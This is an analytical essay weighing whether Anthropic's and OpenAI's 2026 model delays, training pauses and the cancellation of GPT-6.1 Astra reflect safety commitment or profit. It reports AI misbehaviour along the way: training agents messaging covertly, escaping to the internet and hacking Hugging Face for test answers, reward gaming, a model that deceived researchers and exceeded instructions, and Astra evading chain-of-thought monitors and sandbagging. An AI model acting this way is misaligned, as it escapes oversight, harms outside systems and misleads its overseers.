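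How much this proves depends on how much Anthropic stood to gain from being trusted. If the gain was $500m, as in the earlier examples, a commercial developer losing $90m a week would have stopped waiting in less than six weeks, so a wait of nine or more would be convincing. One losing $20m a week would have waited up to 25 weeks. The gain may also have been far larger. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965bn. A reputation for safety that raised this value by 0.15% would have repaid even the highest estimate of the loss. The size of the sacrifice alone cannot show that Anthropic is committed, so its reasons for waiting matter a good deal.

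### Whether Anthropic had enough computing power

A shortage of computing power is the best-documented alternative to the safety explanation. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* reported that Claude had become less reliable as demand outgrew the company's servers. It also quoted an unpublished blog post that Anthropic had accidentally exposed, which said that Mythos was very expensive to run and that the company would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Parekh's *AI*, citing the New York Times, reported that in May Amodei called the company's growth "too hard to handle" and Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre.

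Anthropic denied that this was the reason. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) noted that the company described the restriction as purely a matter of safety. When officials objected to its plan to give 70 more companies access, partly because they doubted it had the capacity, a spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). That may well have been true for 70 more companies, which need far less computing power than the general public would.

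The terms of the June launch suggest that capacity still mattered. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it when it had enough capacity. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reported that when the model came back in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week and then had to buy credits. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, so in June the public got a cheaper successor to the model that partners had been using since April. Some of the four months may have gone into making it cheaper, as the leaked post said would be necessary.

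A commercial developer would have done that work too. As the earlier arithmetic showed, scarce computing power can make it impossible to tell the two types of developer apart. However, a shortage does not fully explain why Anthropic turned paying customers away at any price, and this is the part of the delay that most needs another explanation. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to anyone at $25 and $125, or more, and let the price limit demand. Opus customers might have had slower service, but a company interested only in profit would at least have been tempted.

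### Publicity, partners and politics

Some observers thought Anthropic withheld the model for publicity. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson sympathised with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and pointed out that the company released a version of its supposedly too dangerous model two months later. Lee mentioned outside analysis suggesting that the advance in capability was smaller than advertised. Anthropic was also about to approach investors, who might have been more willing to buy shares if they believed its model was too powerful to sell.

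A commercial developer could easily have made the April announcement for publicity. It would have had less reason to keep waiting, because most of the attention came at the start while the lost sales grew every week. Still, releasing the model after two weeks would have made the warning look ridiculous, so even a publicity stunt might have needed to last a month or two. Critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, but OpenAI had no sales to lose by waiting.

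Selling to a few rich partners could also have been profitable. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, and a headline in The Information, *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*, suggests that customers found it expensive. But to replace $480m in gross profit from public sales at the same 44% margin, the partners would have needed to buy about $1.1bn worth of use, or $22m for each of the first 50. Anthropic was giving the first $100m away. A commercial developer would have sold to everybody else as well, unless the partners were paying for exclusivity, which seems unlikely because Anthropic tried to add more partners within weeks.

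Anthropic's dispute with the government gave it a stronger reason for caution. Its negotiations with the Pentagon had failed, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work around that label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A cyberattack carried out with Mythos then could have ended the reconciliation and led to lawsuits, whatever the company's values. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials opposed even a controlled rollout to about 120 organisations in total.

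Any company would have hesitated to defy the White House, so how Anthropic handled access during May is weak evidence about its character. The White House's objection cannot explain the original decision to withhold the model, because it came three weeks after the April announcement. The June order showed that government action was a real risk. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that officials acted over a disputed *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic had been motivated mainly by fear of the government, it would probably not have launched when it did.

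### How dangerous the model was

Substantial evidence supports Anthropic's own explanation. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises in breaking into practice systems. The delay also gave the partners time to fix flaws before criminals could use Fable 5 to exploit them. By this measure the delay did more good than GPT-2's, which mostly produced research on how people might misuse the model.

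The safeguards are harder to judge. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later it announced that its safeguards were robust enough and put Fable 5 on sale. The company had tested them with outsiders for weeks, and in more than 1,000 hours of a paid contest nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks the model for almost any request. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Perhaps the first post was already out of date when it appeared, or it referred to a release without Fable's broad restrictions. But a reader of both posts could reasonably wonder whether the share sale or the competition had hurried the decision.

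Fear of a scandal would have made a commercially motivated developer withhold a dangerous model too, so the delay doesn't reveal the developer's motive even if the danger was real. Such a developer would differ from a safety-focused one mainly in when it considered the safeguards good enough.

On that point, the restrictions in Fable 5 may be more informative than the four months before it. At launch the model passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are and that rivals use them as a selling point. Anyone can check the restrictions by asking the model a question, and Anthropic bears the commercial cost for as long as they last. That cost may be small, since fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards, but a commercial developer would have a reason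 to trim them as soon as people stopped watching.

### Nine sacrifices and nine complaints

Amodei disclosed the February date while defending Anthropic's whole record. A federal AI bill drafted by the company had leaked, and critics objected that it would override stronger state laws. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's response still didn't address the central issue. He listed nine things the company had done that seemed to conflict with its calls for caution. Two days later, Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that, in his view, had made AI safer at a commercial cost.

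The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). They are paraphrased below. Items in the same row are not answers to each other.

| Amodei's costly decisions | Calvin's contrary items |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Setting up a team to design its own chips |
| Strict biological safeguards | Agreeing deals for $500bn worth of computing power |
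| Delaying Mythos | Letting Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | Dropping its promise to pause unilaterally |
| Supporting export controls | Writing a weaker compliance framework that does not bind it on internal use |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Telling Congress that a misconfiguration explained incidents in which Claude hacked people |
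| Publishing extensive reports and system cards | Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Drafting the federal bill |

Amodei replied that the first four of Calvin's items were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the last three items better. He also argued that many of the complaints followed from Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which a careful company raises industry standards and must be at the frontier to do so.

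This strategy makes much of Calvin's list hard to interpret. A committed developer that believed in it and a commercial developer would both buy $500bn worth of computing power. But the same argument could excuse almost any acceleration, and a company that relies on it should expect people to ask what it would refuse to do to stay ahead. The acceleration continued after Amodei's call. In early November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

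凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) described a good test of fairness that Calvin proposed. He suggested that if OpenAI had done the same nine things as Anthropic, Anthropic's employees would have called them proof that OpenAI put winning first. The test also applies to apparent restraint. If OpenAI had kept an expensive model from the public while its servers were overloaded, Anthropic's employees might not have given it much credit.

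### How to weigh a list the company chose

Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's nine decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, and didn't think any of them was a disguised scheme. But he believed that in several cases legitimate considerations other than safety had forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If Mythos was one of those cases, its delay should count as weaker evidence of Anthropic's safety priorities, even if everything Amodei said about it was true.

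The length of such a list is very weak evidence, and so is a company's own choice of which delays to mention, for the same reason. A large company makes so many decisions in which safety and profit conflict that either type of developer could easily name nine that favoured safety, and a critic of either could just as easily name nine that favoured profit.

The largest item on a list chosen by the company is more useful as evidence than the average one, because a commercial developer would struggle to name a voluntary loss bigger than anything it hoped to gain. By that standard, several of Amodei's items are weak. Reports and system cards cost little compared with revenue of $11.5bn a quarter, and export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The quarrel with the Pentagon looks harder to explain by profit, since the government treated the company as a grave security risk. The gift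 of stock may be the largest item. If it means 5% of the company, it was worth about $48bn at the June valuation, more than 30 times the highest estimate of the Mythos delay's cost. Its value as evidence would depend on who controls the fund.

Outsiders could get better evidence by choosing the questions themselves. They could ask every leading developer, for each model it finished in a given year, when the model was ready, when it went on sale, and what the company had expected the wait to cost. They could then compare Anthropic's answers for Mythos with its answers for the models it released without delay, and with its rivals' answers.

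## OpenAI's Astra models, delayed and cancelled in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. It then cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its instructions. OpenAI gave up something different with each decision, and a commercial developer would have had different reasons for each.

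### The training pause after the Hugging Face attack

The trouble started out of public view. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in a May training run found ways to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet, both without OpenAI's permission. One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the consequences in July did not know about the messages. After the agents overloaded the server on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and had its cybersecurity tests running again by 8 July. The agents soon escaped again, this time attacking Hugging Face in search of answers to a test.

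Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later and made its involvement public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

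A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped to repair its security. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and a second attack could have frightened investors away. Members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after the hack, according to Representative Lieu's office. OpenAI was also losing staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed the recent departures of OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two others who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate but that more researchers would have left without a pause.

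OpenAI insisted that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The order of events makes this hard to believe about the training pause. OpenAI repaired a server and carried on within days when only its own staff could see what the agents were doing, but it paused training for two weeks once the whole industry was watching. Roon, a commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pause but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". Still, no leader seems to have knowingly ignored the warning in May, so the slow response may reveal more about how information travelled inside OpenAI than about its priorities.

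OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. It had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour each, would have cost about $67m. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of a trillion-dollar valuation, so even a small reduction in the risk of another attack would have justified the expense. The pause could have cost far more if rivals had used the time to overtake OpenAI, or less if OpenAI had used some of the idle chips to serve customers.

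OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools, and continued after the pause. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. Years of such monitoring would be better evidence of commitment than two weeks without training, but outsiders can't see whether it continues. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

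### Slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and launched the model two days later.

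Outsiders can't tell how long this delayed the release. The launch came 27 days after the announcement, but the original release date was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI gave up nearly four weeks of sales if it had meant to launch on 7 August, but only one week if it had planned for 27 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that a spokesperson said only that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", including the pause after the Hugging Face attack.

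OpenAI also had less choice about slowing down than a company with no written policy, because its framework required it to have adequate safeguards first. Outside experts were already suggesting that the July attack should have triggered the framework's pause. If OpenAI had ignored its own rules a few weeks later, Congress and the company's staff and critics would have had an obvious complaint. Breaking the promise would probably have hurt OpenAI more than keeping it, so a developer with purely commercial motives would have kept it too.

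The company had more freedom in how it rated the model. It acted on preliminary results and announced its conclusion the day after reaching it. A commercial developer could have called the evidence inconclusive and asked for another month of tests. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay without being asked. This is some evidence of commitment, although the rating was also good advertising. According to Forlini, OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue, and those customers want a model that can find unknown flaws. OpenAI gave them the first access to Astra's full hacking skills, while everyone else got a more restricted version.

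OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards during the delay, and its published results suggest that the model was considerably safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it replaced:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden hacking requests refused, when testers tried to get round the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model tried to attack nearby security systems instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |
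| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | For comparison | About half as many |

Some of this improvement must have come before August, because OpenAI credited long-running research and changes to the earliest stage of training. OpenAI also designed the test in the second row after the Hugging Face attack, so Astra's perfect score may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

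Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could control this text better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. Transformer described a model with dangerous hacking abilities "that researchers can’t understand or confidently control". OpenAI launched it anyway, in a week when Anthropic, Google and Meta also announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

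A committed developer might have waited until it could monitor the model more reliably, or it might have decided that the better behaviour in the table made up for the weaker monitoring, especially as the evasion happened mostly when testers asked for it. But OpenAI itself judged that Astra was dangerous enough to delay and, four weeks later, safe enough to sell, and it was rewriting the framework while it made those judgements. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) no longer took such documents literally, and expected a lab to change a threshold or find a way round it if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. The blogger still thought that both OpenAI and Anthropic had so far made good decisions about what to release and when.

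Helen Toner, whom Sam Altman had tried to remove from OpenAI's board in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. Her praise carries some weight given that history, but she was praising what OpenAI did and didn't address its motives. In her view, pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

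### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". OpenAI described its pause four days later, which made Anthropic look like the less cautious company.

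If Anthropic's safeguards were as good as it believed, it had less reason to pause than OpenAI. But a careless company would also have carried on and given the same explanation. Suppose 60% of committed developers carry on because they have already done enough safety work, and 60% of commercial developers carry on because they expect to avoid a scandal. The rest of both groups pause, the commercial ones because they fear a scandal. Outsiders who see a developer carry on would then learn nothing about which type it is.

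Anthropic had also paused some work, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had also suspended outside hacking tests of those models. It took these steps after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, partly because somebody had left an internet connection open. The company told Axios that it had wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). For at least part of August, therefore, outsiders were probably contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic without knowing that Anthropic had paused too.

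Anthropic had taken other precautions before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it paused all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped building most new features.

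These decisions could be better evidence of commitment than OpenAI's pause, because Anthropic made them without pressure from a public scandal. They also show why a company that prepares early may have less to announce later. However, the only account of them comes from Anthropic, which published it after two weeks of being compared unfavourably with OpenAI. Each decision also had an ordinary business benefit, since a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse product, and a company whose models are stolen loses its main asset.

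The preparation had serious gaps too. Anthropic admitted that it had neglected monitoring of safety tests, especially those run by other organisations. thezvi pointed out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look back. Having missed this, Anthropic could also have been wrong about not needing a pause, even if it was sincere.

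That August, Anthropic was also withholding a model it called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, and its own staff used it heavily, so never selling it was not clearly a bigger sacrifice than selling a model four weeks late. thezvi suggested that it might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals. A commercial developer could also choose to keep a model to itself if the model helped it build the next one.

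### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had been willing to do more than users asked without checking with them. It behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model less than a month earlier.

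Paying customers would have noticed these flaws. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that observers had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at handling tasks without human help, and an agent that works alone has to report honestly on what it has done. Suppose it saves a customer $100 on each task, but in 5% of cases falsely reports that it has finished, and each false report costs the customer $3,000 to find and fix. The false reports then cost the customer an average of $150 per task, $50 more than the agent saves. A commercial developer would therefore have had good reason to fix the model before selling it, even if it cared nothing for the public.

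Cancelling also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it had new products to sell. Because GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, OpenAI lost at most two months of the extra profit GPT-6.1 would have earned. If that was $50m a week for six weeks, the loss was $300m. Another public incident that took 0.5% off a trillion-dollar valuation would have cost shareholders $5bn. On these hypothetical figures, a developer that cared only about money would have cancelled if it thought releasing GPT-6.1 would raise the chance of such an incident by more than six percentage points.

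The timing also made cancelling easier. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up. Altman had welcomed Amodei's call for pacing that month, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after the news broke. At such a time, a company can drop a disappointing model and win praise for caution. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.1 was otherwise good enough to sell well.

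OpenAI's treatment of the two Astra models fits how a commercial developer would behave fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose main weakness was that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, which few customers would notice. It cancelled GPT-6.1, whose weaknesses would have annoyed customers. A developer committed to safety could have made the same choices, because a model that deceives people is more worrying than one that is harder to monitor but behaves better. OpenAI would reveal more about its priorities if a danger that customers would never see led it to withhold a model they would love.

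Other evidence suggests that safety did influence the decision. OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, when it could have sold GPT-6.1 with a warning, restricted it to simple tasks or released it to a few partners first. Its explanation was also unflattering. OpenAI was about to sell shares and could have said only that the model was not ready, but it disclosed that the model was deceptive, although the Journal's report may have left it little room to be vague. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it seems to have enforced this stricter standard soon afterwards on GPT-6.1, at some expense.

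Independent experts mostly approved of the decision but wanted more than the company's word. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but said such choices should not depend only on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered the decision one small step, thought the more AI companies talked about slowing down, the less changed, and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

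Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision, but it also suggests that the decision is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because people don't usually conclude that a carmaker puts safety before profit just because it declined to sell a car with bad brakes. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm, so outsiders can't judge how serious the fault was.

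How much OpenAI gave up by cancelling GPT-6.1 depends on what it changed before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 was largely a repaired GPT-6.1, the cancellation was in effect a delay of some weeks. If OpenAI went back to an earlier stage of training, it also lost the computing power it had used on GPT-6.1 since that stage. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, and that developers need evidence of improvement beyond those tests. A developer in a hurry would be more likely to accept better scores as enough.

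In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Saying so carried some risk for a company planning to sell shares, since investors generally prefer to hear that products are on schedule. But high standards may also be an easier explanation to give investors than technical trouble. OpenAI released two Astra models within three months that autumn. That pace is slow only if it had planned more releases, and GPT-6.1 is the only unreleased model that the public has heard of.

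## Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into real computer systems. When Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November, Dario Amodei said that no incident had caused it. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, and their price rose sharply on the day of the announcement.

### What Anthropic delayed

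Journalists disagreed that day about whether Anthropic had delayed training, internal use or public release. It had delayed all three, but in separate decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described these steps:

| What Anthropic delayed | Amodei's words | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | "delayed the pretraining of our next model" | Six weeks or more, with a new start date in January |
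| Releasing new models to the public | "paused the general release of new frontier models" | Until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse |
| Staff use of one model | "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened its monitoring |
| Using new models to develop their successors | A wait for each model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

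The paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that the six-week delay applies only to pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead applied it to public release and staff use. Amodei had mentioned delays to release and staff use separately, as examples of costly delays the company had already accepted. Eadicicco was therefore right that Anthropic had paused releases, and Gangwar that it had postponed pretraining. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model, but the company had not yet begun training that model.

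Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Because the company judges its own progress, outsiders could not easily tell an extension made for safety from an ordinary scheduling delay.

Anthropic is also moving staff from the teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, and more than 100 others are now following, including several of the capability teams' most senior leaders, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The security and alignment work includes building restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning up training data and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which relayed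 a TechCrunch report.

The transfers may be better evidence of commitment than the delay, because the more than 100 people transferred and their former colleagues will know if the company quietly moves them back. For now, the transfers may be a smaller sacrifice than they seem, because staff who prepare large training runs have less to do while the next run is on hold. Anthropic will sacrifice more if they stay in their new jobs after January.

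### How much slower Anthropic will go

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he added in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thought the effect on dangerous capabilities would be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model the training delay sets those capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, which the group considered a slight underestimate. Much of the progress in this model comes from research, which Anthropic has not stopped.

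These two judgements are compatible. Suppose the next model will earn an extra $100m a week in profit, and continuing research recovers two of the six weeks. Anthropic then loses $400m in profit, even if the world's most dangerous AI arrives only a few days later. The lost profit is the relevant evidence about the company's character. The safety benefit depends mostly on the success of the security and alignment work, which Amodei gave as the main purpose of the delay.

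The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group thought this would postpone the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively, but stressed that all these figures are very uncertain.

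A few weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so it now gives up more than before by keeping its best model out of that research for two weeks. However, Amodei called the wait an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking a promise.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. They kept climbing, and Ortutay reported that they closed up 15.9% at $106.45.

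Investors usually dislike delays. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, examined 101 companies that announced a new product would be late. The announcements reduced market value by 5.25% on average, adjusted for movements in the wider market. Companies that announce a late product are often admitting that something has gone wrong, but Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a choice, and the model was probably still months from going on sale.

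Many technology shares rose that Monday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) and Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026):

| Share or index | Rise on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | 10.1% |
| CoreWeave (AI data centres) | Almost 9% by mid-afternoon |
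| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 8.3% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 7.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% |
| S&P 500 | 0.65% |

Anthropic's shares beat the Nasdaq by about 14 percentage points, and investors may have been rewarding the company for slowing down. But on the same day they also rewarded Alphabet for its progress, and its shares beat the index by almost six points after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Alphabet's Gemini Neon model among the best available.

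Hendricks and Singhal could average over 101 announcements, which cancelled out much of the unrelated news, but this isn't possible with one company on one day. Researchers also need to know how a share normally moves to identify an unusual move, and Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the essay. In that time they had fallen from the offer price of $83 into the $70s and recovered. They rose by about 11% on the last trading day before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so a jump of this size could happen without the announcement of a delay.

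The rise in Anthropic's shares may also have come from rumours, which spread over the weekend, that the company had used AI to find a way to defeat widely used encryption. On Monday morning, about three hours before Axios reported the essay, the German site Finanzen.net published *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), which discussed the rising shares and a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thought the rumours were the biggest factor. The South Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등*, credited the decision to put safety first.

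The timing of the day's gain is inconclusive. Axios reported the essay shortly before trading began, so the opening price could reflect it, but that price also reflected a weekend of rumours. More than half of the gain came after the opening, when investors could already have read about the delay.

That evening Anthropic published research on weaknesses in *post-quantum* encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The research was less alarming than the rumours, yet the shares held their value on Tuesday morning (Tangermann, *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, 2026). That is some evidence that the rumours were not the only cause. But investors may have expected more to come, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the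 internet.

### What a rise would mean for other companies

Suppose the delay itself did raise the share price. Investors take lost sales into account, so they must have expected the delay's benefits to exceed its cost. In the numerical model, this would mean that the reward for being trusted is worth more than a commercial developer loses in six weeks. Such a developer would copy the delay, so the delay could not show that Anthropic's priorities were different. Anthropic might still lose revenue, but its shareholders would expect to recover the money in other ways.

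Anthropic had to decide before it knew how investors would react. According to 김, the day's rise added 252 trillion won to its market value. At 1,500 won to the dollar, that is about $168bn, which implies that the company was worth about $1.06tn beforehand. If it had expected the average fall that Hendricks and Singhal found, it would have expected to lose more than $50bn in market value. Going ahead with the delay would then have been strong evidence of commitment, but it would have been hardly any evidence if the company had expected a rise, and nobody outside the company knows which it expected.

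The next company to announce a delay will know what happened after Anthropic's. Even if the rumours caused the whole rise, executives who believe that investors reward caution will find a delay easier to approve, so outsiders should give them less credit for it.

### Protests, politics and codebreaking

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after raising $81bn in its stock-market listing, the largest on record. If it had wanted to sell shares by looking responsible, it would have done better to announce the delay before the sale. However, the new shares amounted to less than a tenth of the company, so most of its owners still stood to gain from a higher price.

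The company also faced criticism over safety. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

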